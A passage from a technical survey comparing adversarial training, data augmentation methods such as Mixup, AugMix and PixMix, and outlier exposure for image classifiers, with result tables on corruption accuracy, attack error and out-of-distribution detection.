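| AugMix with consistency loss, and RLAT | 89.6 | 61.1 |

AugMix beats both kinds of adversarial training on both datasets, and adding RLAT improves it further, so the two methods seem to help in partly different ways. But RLAT more than doubled training time on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary training, and in the last row it lowered clean accuracy on the ImageNet classes from 88.4% to 87.1%.

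These small budgets suit corruptions, but someone who must also defend against adversarial changes of 8/255 needs a much larger training budget. They should also measure accuracy on fog and contrast separately before using the network outdoors.

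## Checking whether adversarial training helps or harms OOD detection

Adversarial training normally uses only pictures of known classes, so it doesn't directly train a network how to respond to unknown ones. It still changes the logits and activations used to compute familiarity scores, which could make ordinary pictures of unknown classes easier or harder to flag. It might also protect a detector from someone who alters a picture to change its familiarity score. In published tests, adversarial training with the usual limits on perturbation size has mostly made detectors worse on ordinary pictures and only partly protected them against attacks.

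### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, so that only the training method differed. Fourteen were trained on PGD attacks, with perturbation budgets from near zero to 8/255. The others included an ordinary baseline and networks trained with data augmentation, contrastive learning or newer training recipes. None of the networks was designed for OOD detection.

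The researchers ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network and chose each detector's settings again for each one, since the default settings suit ordinary training. They used eight sets of unfamiliar images: the five ImageNet sets from OpenOOD, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and simple synthetic images like those a faulty sensor might produce. Each AUROC and FPR95 below is therefore an average of 168 results, rounded to a whole per cent:

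| Training budget | Clean accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 89 | 42 |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 75 | 89 | 44 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70 | 86 | 52 |
| ℓ2, 3 | 63 | 80 | 66 |
| ℓ2, 5 | 56 | 74 | 71 |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 74 | 87 | 48 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 72 | 86 | 53 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 69 | 83 | 59 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 64 | 80 | 65 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 55 | 71 | 73 |

Adversarial training with a very small perturbation budget does almost no harm to OOD detection. At 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, AUROC is about nine points lower than without adversarial training, and detectors wrongly accept about two thirds of OOD images instead of two fifths.

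Detectors vary widely around these averages. Scores based on the softmax probabilities get much worse as the budget grows, while distance scores such as nearest neighbours lose less. Krumpl and colleagues split the variation in AUROC across all 56 networks into its sources. The type of unfamiliar picture accounted for 34% of it, the network's training for 10% and the choice of detector for 7%. Another 21% came from the pairing of network and detector, so the average performance of each does not predict how well the two will work together. Without the near-OOD sets, on which every detector struggles, the pairing accounted for about a third of the variation.

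Across the 56 networks, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and AUROC was only 0.04, although many researchers have assumed that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection. The correlation was 0.38 among networks up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.2%, and −0.08 above that, because some methods that raise accuracy make detection worse. Most of the networks below the baseline were adversarially trained, so the positive correlation there largely reflects the effect of the perturbation budget. It is weak evidence that raising accuracy in some other way would improve detection.

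All these results are for ResNet-50. The researchers also tested four transformers, but none of them was adversarially trained.

### Earlier tests

In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) had already found that adversarial training can harm OOD detection. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255 and tested it on ordinary photographs from VOC12. Across four detectors that depend on the classifier, FPR95 was between 11% and 25% with a normally trained network, and between 61% and 69% with the adversarially trained one.

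Croce and colleagues then checked the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, using plain confidence as the familiarity score and CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures as the unfamiliar sets. Adversarial training with the ℓ∞ norm made detection worse, while networks trained with the ℓ2 norm did about as well as ordinary ones. Extra training data improved detection for ordinary networks but did not improve it similarly for the ℓ∞ ones.

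RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows changes about 3.5 times as long as its ℓ2 budget does, so its results don't show that ℓ2 training is safe for detection. The 2026 results allow a fairer comparison. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so changing all of them by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. Training with that ℓ∞ budget gave an AUROC of 86%, the same as training with an ℓ2 budget of 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows a length of about 3.0 and gave 83%, while an ℓ2 budget of 3 gave 80%. At similar lengths, ℓ2 training did no less harm, so the size of the budget probably explains most of what Croce and colleagues saw.

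Zhu and colleagues had also varied the budget, with eight ImageNet networks trained on ℓ2 attacks. Small budgets made little difference. At a budget of 1, the confidence detector's error rate was 15.3 percentage points higher than with an ordinary network. This figure isn't directly comparable with the three-point loss of AUROC in the table above, because Zhu and colleagues count accepting any wrongly labelled picture as a mistake (the error rule), and an adversarially trained network mislabels more pictures. Their strict 99% threshold can also reveal a problem that AUROC mostly hides by averaging over all thresholds. Even FPR95 in the 2026 study rose by about nine points at the same budget.

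The best detector for a robust network also depends on this choice. Confidence was almost always the best of the nine detectors that Zhu and colleagues tried on their robust networks, because it is good at catching images the network mislabels. For detecting new classes alone, the 2026 results favour distance scores.

### Why detection gets worse

One possible cause, proposed by Krumpl and colleagues, is that adversarial training shrinks the gaps between a network's logits. In their account, the network learns to give the same label to a whole region around each training picture, including altered versions that look partly like another class, and becomes less certain about all of them. Its confidence on familiar pictures then falls towards its confidence on unfamiliar ones. The researchers examined logit distributions only for the baseline and three networks trained with other methods, so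 they did not measure whether adversarial training has this effect.

Croce and colleagues found direct evidence that the ℓ∞ networks on RobustBench are underconfident, which means that they are right more often than their confidence suggests. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points for these networks and 4 for an ordinary one. The ℓ2 networks, whose detection had not suffered, were sometimes better calibrated than ordinary ones.

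But underconfidence alone can't explain poor detection. Suppose a familiar picture of a horse has logits of 5, 3 and 1, and an unfamiliar picture of a camel has logits of 2, 1 and 0. If training halves every logit, the horse's confidence falls from 87% to 67% and the camel's from 67% to 51%, so the horse still scores higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it falls only if confidence drops more for some familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, multiplying a network's logits by a positive constant can correct its average confidence but doesn't change the AUROC of the maximum-logit score.

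The problem may start before the logits. Song and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the activations in the last convolutional layer. CIFAR-10 pictures were clearly separate from the out-of-distribution datasets in the ordinary network, but overlapped considerably with them in the adversarially trained one. Such maps can distort distances, but the Mahalanobis detector, which uses activations and ignores the logits, also did worse on photographs after adversarial training. Its FPR95 rose from 10.8% to 63.5% on VOC12 and from 7.3% to 46.0% on ImageNet photographs, but hardly changed on handwritten digits (8.9% and 9.4%). The network may have stopped using some of the fine detail that distinguishes one kind of photograph from another, while digits remained different in obvious ways.

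Despite the overlap, an adversarially trained network can still hold the information needed to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with HAT, a form of adversarial training that tries to preserve clean accuracy. On eight unfamiliar sets, plain confidence had an AUROC of 77.0% and a variant of the Mahalanobis score had 87.8%. A small network trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures, using activations from a HAT network, reached about 94%. It had an advantage because it saw some unfamiliar pictures in training, but it could not have done so well if the activations no longer differed between familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

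### How much is just lost accuracy?

Networks tend to give lower familiarity scores to pictures they mislabel. An adversarially trained network mislabels more clean pictures, so its AUROC would fall even if it were no worse at telling a correctly labelled horse from a camel. If a is the clean accuracy, then

AUROC = a × AUROC for correctly labelled pictures + (1 − a) × AUROC for mislabelled pictures

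Across the 56 networks, AUROC was on average about 10 points lower for mislabelled pictures than for correctly labelled ones. Training with a budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 21 points, which by itself would reduce AUROC by about 0.21 × 10, or 2 points, but the actual drop was 18. For plain confidence the gap was 23 points, which would account for a drop of about 5. These gaps are averages over all kinds of training and may differ for robust networks. Still, Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they looked only at correctly labelled pictures, so the extra mistakes explain only a small part of the drop.

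Low accuracy could also be a sign that a network has learned less about its classes in general, which would hurt detection of every kind. To check this, we can compare adversarially trained networks with networks that are about as inaccurate for other reasons. A network trained briefly with contrastive learning had a clean accuracy of 69% and an AUROC of 84%, almost the same as the network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 (69% and 83%). But the network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 had a lower AUROC than a network trained only on restyled photographs (80% against 85%), even though it was more accurate (63% against 60%). There are too few networks here to be sure, but the results are consistent with moderate budgets reducing detection about as much as the lost accuracy would suggest, and large budgets reducing it by more than that.

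### Attacks on the detector

An attacker can change a picture's familiarity score with the same method used to change its label, by following the gradient of the score instead of the gradient of the classification loss. Raising the score of a camel, which is not a known class, gets it past the detector, and the classifier then labels it as one of the known classes. An attacker can also lower the score of a horse so that the detector rejects a picture the classifier could have handled. Frequent rejections of this kind could make a system useless.

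When the attacker can do both, AUROC becomes

attacked AUROC = P[ min over δ of s(x + δ) > max over δ′ of s(u + δ′) ]

where x is a random familiar picture, u is a random unfamiliar one, and both changes stay within the budget. Take the ten invented scores from which the report calculated an AUROC of 84% by hand, and suppose an attack can move any score by 0.22. Raising the scores of the unfamiliar pictures lowers AUROC to 64%, and so does lowering the scores of the familiar ones. Doing both lowers it to 36%. That is worse than guessing, since a detector that ignored the picture and returned a random number would stay at 50% under any attack.

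Non-adversarial corruption can also make out-of-distribution images harder to detect. Song and colleagues applied 22 types of corruption to these images and found that geometric changes and blur made the Mahalanobis detector miss about five times as many images from VOC12 and ImageNet. They had expected corruption to make the images easier to detect.

Deliberate changes were far more effective. The table shows the FPR95 of four detectors on VOC12, in per cent, with and without attacks of up to 8/255. ODIN slightly adjusts each picture and rescales the logits before computing the confidence score. The last two detectors also train the classifier to give low confidence on unfamiliar pictures.

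| Detector | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 17.8 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 10.8 | 63.5 | 95.4 | 86.8 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 25.3 | 61.4 | 96.3 | 63.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 23.4 | 68.7 | 99.5 | 62.0 |

Adversarial training cut ODIN's measured FPR95 under attack by more than half, to 46.8%, but the attack was not the strongest available. Unaltered pictures got past the detector 65.3% of the time, and an attacker could simply leave them unaltered, so ODIN's true FPR95 under the worst allowed change is at least 65.3%. The attack also aimed to make the classifier choose a particular label, which probably made it less effective against the detector.

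Adversarial training did more to stop the attacker from choosing the label, which is closer to what it is designed for. The share of VOC12 images that passed the ODIN detector and received the attacker's chosen label fell from 100% to 21.7%.

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a later paper on finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a network. It also reports that adversarially trained classifiers resist altered pictures of known classes but remain vulnerable to altered pictures of unknown ones. According to the paper, they are most vulnerable to near-OOD pictures because these lie closer to the boundary of what the network treats as familiar.

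Testing an OOD detector's robustness requires attacking the detector itself. Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-examined OSAD, a defence whose developers had attacked only its classifier. OSAD's detection AUROC was 81.3% under an attack on the classifier but 54.4% under an attack on the familiarity score. Its classification accuracy was lower under the classifier attack (41.9%) than under the score attack (77.7%).

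### Training on attacked outliers

If adversarial training fails to protect a detector because it never includes unfamiliar pictures, an obvious remedy is to include some. RATIO, which Augustin, Meinke and Hein introduced in 2020, and a similar method called ALOE both do this. They minimise

average over familiar (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ] + λ × average over outliers u of [ max over δ of L(u + δ, uniform) ]

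The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training. In the right-hand term, the target for each outlier is an equal probability for every known class, so the attack changes the outlier to make the network's confidence as high as possible, and training then lowers that confidence. λ sets the weight of this term. RATIO limits the size of the changes in the ℓ2 norm, and ALOE in the ℓ∞ norm.

This can reverse the harm to ordinary detection. Croce and colleagues found that the network from Augustin, Meinke and Hein detected out-of-distribution images better than standard networks did, while the other ℓ2 networks only matched the standard ones.

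Protection against attacks has been harder to achieve. The developers of ALOE used a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it and several other methods with a budget of 8/255, then attacked the detectors with the same budget. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over eight unfamiliar sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

| Training and score | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
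|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, confidence | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| HAT, confidence | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| Adversarial with unaltered outliers, confidence | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| Adversarially Trained Discriminator | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The transformer was almost perfect without an attack, but under attack it ranked every pair of pictures the wrong way round. ALOE improved on plain adversarial training in every column, but it was still well below 50% when both kinds of picture were attacked. Attacking the outliers during training did surprisingly little to protect unfamiliar pictures, since unaltered outliers gave nearly the same result (52.7% against 53.8%). HAT, which uses no outliers, did slightly better than either.

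Azizmalayeri and colleagues blame the choice of outliers. A training set of outliers can cover only a small part of what a detector might meet, and the method works well only if the two are similar. Their own method, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), adds artificial outliers. It has three parts:

1. A HAT network with its last layer removed turns each picture into a list of activations, h(x). This network stays fixed.
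2. A generator turns random numbers z into made-up activations, G(z), and learns to make them resemble those of familiar pictures.
3. A discriminator takes a list of activations and returns q, its estimate of the probability that they come from a familiar picture. This is the familiarity score.

The discriminator learns to raise the following total, and the generator learns to lower it:

average over familiar x of log[ min over δ of q(h(x + δ)) ] + α × average over outliers u of log[ 1 − max over δ of q(h(u + δ)) ] + (1 − α) × average over z of log[ 1 − q(G(z)) ]

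The real outliers were photographs of food, and α was 0.5. Training applied adversarial attacks to the in-distribution images and the food photographs, but not to the generator's output, because the generator was already being trained to fool the discriminator. Attacking that output as well did not help in tests.

The detector depends on the robust activations. Replacing the HAT network with an ordinary one cut AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9% when both kinds of picture were attacked. Keeping the HAT network but training the discriminator without attacks gave 51.1%. Adversarially training the classifier therefore helps in building a robust detector, even though the usual detection scores perform worse when applied directly to such a classifier.

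Protecting familiar pictures may conflict with protecting unfamiliar ones. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues show that training on attacked familiar points pushes the boundary away from them, while training on attacked outliers pushes it back. The boundary can stay farther than the attack budget from both kinds of point only where they are more than twice that budget apart. Real photographs should usually meet this condition, since a picture of a horse and one of a camel almost always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. The difficulty more likely comes from what a network can learn from a limited number of pictures.

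ATD's results look more trustworthy than those of many earlier defences. The researchers attacked it with 100 steps of PGD, compared with 10 for the other methods, and aimed the attack at the score. They also tested ATD on pictures altered to fool other detectors. These did less damage than direct attacks, as they should if ATD's gradients are not misleading. But every direct attack was a form of PGD with a single random start, and stronger attacks have often broken defences that survived PGD. The average over eight test sets also includes easy ones such as handwritten digits, so protection on near-OOD pictures may be weaker than the average suggests. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ATD's AUROC was 87.7% without attacks and 55.3% when both familiar and OOD pictures were attacked, which is only slightly better than guessing.

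## Checking what data augmentation and outlier training do to the other two

Developers use data augmentation mainly to raise accuracy on clean or corrupted images, and outlier exposure to improve OOD detection. Both take less compute than adversarial training because they don't search for an attack at every training step. In published tests, some augmentations that raise accuracy on corrupted images also improve OOD detection, while others harm it. Outlier exposure improves detection a great deal but does little for accuracy on corrupted images and sometimes lowers it. Neither method gives much protection against adversarial attacks.

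### How the methods change the training pictures

Mixup, introduced in *mixup* (2017), trains on blends of two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j and ỹ = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

Each label y is a list of probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If λ is 0.7, a horse picture blended with a dog picture gets the label "70% horse, 30% dog". The program draws a new λ for each blend from a distribution with a setting α. When α is close to zero, nearly every blend is almost entirely one picture, so Mixup is nearly the same as ordinary training.

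*CutMix* (2019) replaces a rectangle of one picture with the matching rectangle from another. If a patch from a dog picture covers 30% of a horse picture, the label is again 70% horse and 30% dog.

*AugMix* (2019) uses only one training picture at a time and keeps its label:

1. Make three altered copies, each with one to three simple operations such as rotation.
2. Blend the copies, using random weights that add up to one.
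3. Blend the result with the original picture.

A long chain of operations can quickly ruin a picture, so AugMix blends several short chains to give variety with less damage. The full method also uses a consistency loss, which averages the network's probabilities for the original picture and two AugMix versions, then penalises the network for how far each prediction is from that average.

PixMix, from Hendrycks and colleagues, adds patterns from 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images made to excite one part of a network as strongly as possible. It works as follows:

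1. Start with the training picture or, half the time, an altered copy of it.
2. Choose a number of rounds at random, from zero to four.
3. In each round, take either a new altered copy or one of the patterns, and add it to the picture or multiply the two together, with random weights.
4. Keep the original label, so a horse with a faint fractal across it is still "horse".

Outlier exposure leaves the training pictures alone and adds a collection of pictures from outside the classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes the general method, which for classifiers usually minimises

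average over familiar (x, y) of L(x, y) + w × average over outliers u of L(u, uniform)

where w sets the weight of the outliers and L(u, uniform) = −(1/K) × [log p_1(u) + … + log p_K(u)]. This is the RATIO loss without the attacks. Suppose an outlier gets logits of 5 for horse, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. Its loss is 2.14. Three equal logits would give the lowest possible loss, log 3 or 1.10, so training pushes the network towards having no preference among its classes. The hope is that it will respond in the same way to unfamiliar pictures that were not in the outlier collection.

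### Results on CIFAR

Hendrycks and colleagues compared these methods on all three problems. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results as percentages. The adversarial attack is 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

| Training | Clean error | Corruption error | Attack error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.3 | 50.0 | 96.8 | 77.7 |
| Mixup | 21.1 | 48.0 | 97.4 | 71.7 |
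| CutMix | 20.3 | 51.5 | 97.0 | 74.4 |
| AutoAugment | 19.6 | 47.0 | 98.1 | 80.4 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 35.4 | 95.6 | 84.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 21.9 | 50.3 | 97.0 | 90.3 |
| PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 92.9 | 89.3 |

Outlier exposure raised AUROC for out-of-distribution detection by almost 13 points but left the corruption and adversarial errors nearly unchanged. The figures used here come from the paper's appendix. Its main table gives 51.5% and 97.2% for these two errors, but the changes are small either way.

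PixMix improved all three, but its gain against attacks has little practical value because the network still labelled only 7.1% of the attacked pictures correctly. The leading adversarially trained network for CIFAR-100 labels 44.8% correctly under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, with a perturbation budget four times as large. On ImageNet, the 2/255 attack reduced the accuracy of every augmentation method in the comparison to zero.

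The improvement in detection surprised Hendrycks and colleagues. PixMix trains a network to give the usual label to a picture with a strange pattern on it, so one might expect the network to have more trouble telling strange pictures from ordinary ones.

Their further experiments on CIFAR-100 help to identify where the gains come from. One replaced the fractals and feature visualisations with the 300,000 random photographs used as outliers in outlier exposure. Blending these photographs into the training pictures, with the labels kept, gave a corruption error of 34.5% and an AUROC of 86.2%, compared with 50.3% and 90.3% when they were used as outliers. Whether the photographs help with corruption therefore depends on what the network has to learn from them.

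Another version used no outside pictures and blended each training picture only with altered copies of itself. Its corruption error was 34.1% and its AUROC 86.5%, so the blending procedure accounts for most of PixMix's gain on both problems. Its attack error, however, was 96.7%, no better than with ordinary training.

AugMix had opposite effects on detection for the two CIFAR datasets, although it greatly reduced corruption error on both:

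| Dataset | Corruption error, ordinary | Corruption error, AugMix | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.0 | 35.4 | 77.7 | 84.9 |

The reason is unclear. These networks trained without AugMix's consistency loss, which needs at least three times as much memory, so the full method might behave differently. An effect on detection found with ten classes may not hold with a hundred.

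### When outlier exposure harms accuracy

Outlier exposure can harm accuracy more than the CIFAR-100 figures suggest. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. It improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of known classes with a changed appearance, including CIFAR-10-C, and considerably on clean pictures.

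Hendrycks and colleagues had found that outlier exposure slightly reduced error on CIFAR-10-C, from 26.4% to 25.1%. The two groups used different networks and different outliers. Li and colleagues took theirs from TIN-597, a set of small object photographs, some of which may look much like corrupted CIFAR pictures. If a blurred horse resembles an outlier, training the network to be unsure about the outlier will also make it less sure about the horse. That would fit the theorem in *The Best of Both Worlds*, in which the conflict depends on how similar the corrupted and unknown pictures are. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by changing only the outliers.

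As with ALOE, the choice of outliers limits what the network learns to detect. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave a classifier an extra class for outliers instead of a uniform target. The known classes were keyboard and porcupine, and the outliers were cups and skyscrapers. The network could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier set.

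### Results on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Their results, in per cent, show why corruption accuracy is a poor guide to detection:

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 79.7 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 55.0 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.8 | 59.8 | 78.4 |
| AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 | 84.2 |
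| Stylized-ImageNet | 25.4 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 84.8 |
| Noise2Net | 22.7 | 71.6 | 57.7 | 84.8 |
| EDSR noise | 23.5 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 71.7 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 85.7 |

EDSR noise and PixMix have almost the same mCE, but their AUROCs differ by 14 points. EDSR noise and Noise2Net both distort the training images by passing them through a network with randomly disturbed weights, but one lowers AUROC by eight points and the other raises it by five.

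Mixup lowers AUROC by 7.5 points but raises the area under the precision-recall curve from 48.6% to 51.3%. The second measure depends more on the pictures that the detector scores as least familiar, so Mixup may make the most obvious outliers slightly easier to detect while making the rest harder.

PixMix's improvement on corrupted pictures is also uneven. It cuts corruption error from 80% to 51% on impulse noise and from 75% to 53% on contrast, but only from 81% to 77% on motion blur. On ImageNet-C-bar it helps most with corruptions that overlay a regular pattern. Error falls from 86% to 48% on concentric waves, for example, but only from 48% to 44% on refraction. The regular patterns may resemble some of the fractals and feature visualisations used in training, so part of the gain on them could come from overlap between the training and test images.

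### Did PixMix's detection gain depend on the test sets?

The AUROC figures above are averages over seven unfamiliar sets, and three of those sets contain computer-generated noise or blobs instead of photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues break down the average for one further experiment, with scenes from Places365 as the familiar pictures. The table gives AUROC in per cent:

| Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | PixMix |
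|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Two-valued noise | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Generated blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Scenes from 69 other classes | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Average of all seven | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |

PixMix seems almost as good as outlier exposure on average across the seven sets, but roughly five sixths of its total improvement comes from the three synthetic ones. It gains an average of 46 points on those and only about 6.5 on the four sets of photographs, where outlier exposure gains about 13. Neither method helps much with scenes from new classes, the set closest to the training data.

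The CIFAR and ImageNet averages include the same three synthetic sets. PixMix's six-point gain on ImageNet could come entirely from a 14-point rise on each synthetic set, with no change on photographs. The paper doesn't report the ImageNet results for each set separately, so this is only a possibility, but it makes the average weak evidence that PixMix helps a classifier flag photographs of unfamiliar objects, such as a camel.

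Detecting noise from a broken camera is still somewhat useful, but a developer could add a simple check for it without retraining the classifier.

### Twenty-one detectors instead of one

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks in January 2026, covering most of these augmentations. The table gives averages over 21 detectors and eight unfamiliar datasets, rounded to a whole per cent. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

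| Training | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 | 4 | 89 | 42 |
| AutoAugment | 78 | 3 | 90 | 40 |
| AugMix | 78 | 2 | 90 | 41 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 76 | 3 | 89 | 41 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77 | 1 | 88 | 45 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78 | 2 | 87 | 46 |
| RegMixup | 77 | 3 | 88 | 46 |
| NoisyMix | 77 | 13 | 86 | 51 |
| Mixup | 78 | 20 | 84 | 53 |
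| CutMix | 79 | 19 | 80 | 59 |

AugMix and PixMix both perform about as well as ordinary training, so the clear gains in the earlier ImageNet results have largely disappeared. The 90-epoch PixMix network has a clean error of 22.6%, exactly what Hendrycks and colleagues reported after 90 epochs. It may well be the same network, so a difference in networks probably doesn't explain why PixMix's gains disappeared.

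The remaining possible explanations for the difference are the test sets and the detectors. Krumpl and colleagues' eight test sets also include some synthetic images, the kind on which PixMix does best, so the difference isn't simply due to leaving those images out. The detectors may matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues give one AUROC per network, probably based on plain confidence, the usual baseline. An augmentation can improve that score and still disrupt the activation patterns that other detectors use. The averages alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the detectors, but results for plain confidence on each test set would.

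Mixup's effect is more consistent, lowering AUROC by 7.5 points in the earlier comparison and 5 in this one. CutMix lowered it by only 1.3 points in the earlier comparison but by about nine here. The two comparisons used different CutMix networks. The newer one is 1.5 points more accurate on clean images, and it has the highest clean accuracy in the table but the worst detection. *CutMix* reported that the method improves both robustness and uncertainty estimates, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless the benefit only appears with certain detectors or test sets.

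Changing the detector can recover part of the loss. Krumpl and colleagues found that heavy augmentation did the most harm to scores based on the logits or on a specific pattern of activations. It did less harm to distance scores such as nearest neighbours, and to GRAM, which checks whether signals within several layers vary together in the usual way. GRAM's average AUROC across the 56 networks was only 1.7 points lower than its AUROC on the ordinary network. SCALE and ReAct are excellent on the ordinary network but much less reliable on the others, probably because their developers designed and tested them on ordinary networks.

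### Why mixed labels squeeze the scores

The four networks with the lowest AUROC in the table include all three trained mainly on mixed labels (CutMix, Mixup and NoisyMix). They also have by far the largest calibration errors. The loss function may explain this.

*Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) notes that ordinary cross-entropy reaches zero only when the prediction equals the label exactly. For a picture labelled "100% horse", that would require an infinite gap between the horse logit and the others, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap.

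A mixed label removes this incentive. For a picture labelled 70% horse and 30% dog, the best prediction is 70% and 30%, which needs a gap of only log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, between the two logits. That prediction has a loss of 0.61, while a prediction of 99% horse and 1% dog has a loss of 1.39. Large logit gaps therefore raise the loss on blended pictures, and because the same weights also process clear pictures, the gaps shrink there too.

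*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows the effect in a model with one input, x, which is either −1 or 1. The label is positive a quarter of the time when x is −1 and three quarters of the time when x is 1. The model predicts a positive label with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(b + wx))), and ordinary training gives b = 0 and w = log 3, or about 1.10. At those values, the gradient of the Mixup loss with respect to w is positive, so Mixup training lowers w and brings the model's predictions for the two inputs closer together.

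The paper proves the direction of the change, but in this example the change is tiny. Solving for the new optimum numerically gives a w of about 1.09. The effect is much larger when the labels contain no noise. If every example at −1 were labelled negative and every example at 1 positive, ordinary training would increase w without limit, while Mixup would stop it at about 3.5, where the model's confidence on the original inputs is about 97%. Photo datasets such as CIFAR are closer to this noise-free case because most of their labels are correct.

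As with adversarial training, smaller gaps lower AUROC only if familiar pictures lose more of their score than unfamiliar ones. This may happen because once a clear horse has reached the permitted confidence, learning more evidence that it is a horse doesn't reduce the training loss. A camel that shares a few of the horse's features can then score nearly as high. Consistent with this, Krumpl and colleagues found that networks trained with Mixup and CutMix had more compressed activations and a narrower range of maximum logits, with more overlap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

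The results for RegMixup support the explanation. RegMixup trains on the clean pictures with their full labels as well as on the blends, so training still rewards separating clear pictures. Its calibration error is 3%, compared with 20% for Mixup, and it loses only about one point of AUROC.

Lower confidence can help on corrupted pictures, where ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, Mixup cut a measure of calibration error from 22.7% to 12.1% on corrupted pictures but raised it from 6.4% to 12.5% on clean ones.

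Mixed labels are neither necessary nor sufficient for poor detection. EDSR noise leaves every label unchanged but still lowered AUROC by eight points. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined CutMix with PixMix on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 89.5%, slightly above PixMix alone and 15 points above CutMix alone. A developer who wants CutMix's clean accuracy may therefore be able to avoid the drop in detection performance by adding PixMix, though the CIFAR-100 average includes the same synthetic sets as before.

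### Training for corruption accuracy and detection together

Some methods are designed both to classify altered pictures of known classes and to flag new classes. SCONE, from *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), learns from "wild" data, the unlabelled pictures that a system meets in use. These are an unsorted mixture of familiar scenes, known classes with a changed look, and new classes.

SCONE uses the energy score, s(x), and accepts a picture if the score is at least zero. An earlier method, WOODS, trained the network to reject as many wild pictures as possible while still accepting nearly all the labelled ones. The foggy horses often ended up on the wrong side of the threshold, with the camels. SCONE adds a margin m, greater than zero:

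minimise the share of wild pictures with s(x) ≥ 0, while
- at most a small share of labelled pictures has s(x) ≤ m, and
- the error on labelled pictures stays below a set limit.

Suppose m is 5. A clear picture of a horse now has to score above 5, not just above 0. A foggy picture of a horse shares many of the same features, so its score tends to rise too, perhaps to 2, which is enough for the detector to accept it. A picture of a camel shares fewer of those features and can stay below 0. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* reports better accuracy on altered pictures and better out-of-distribution detection.

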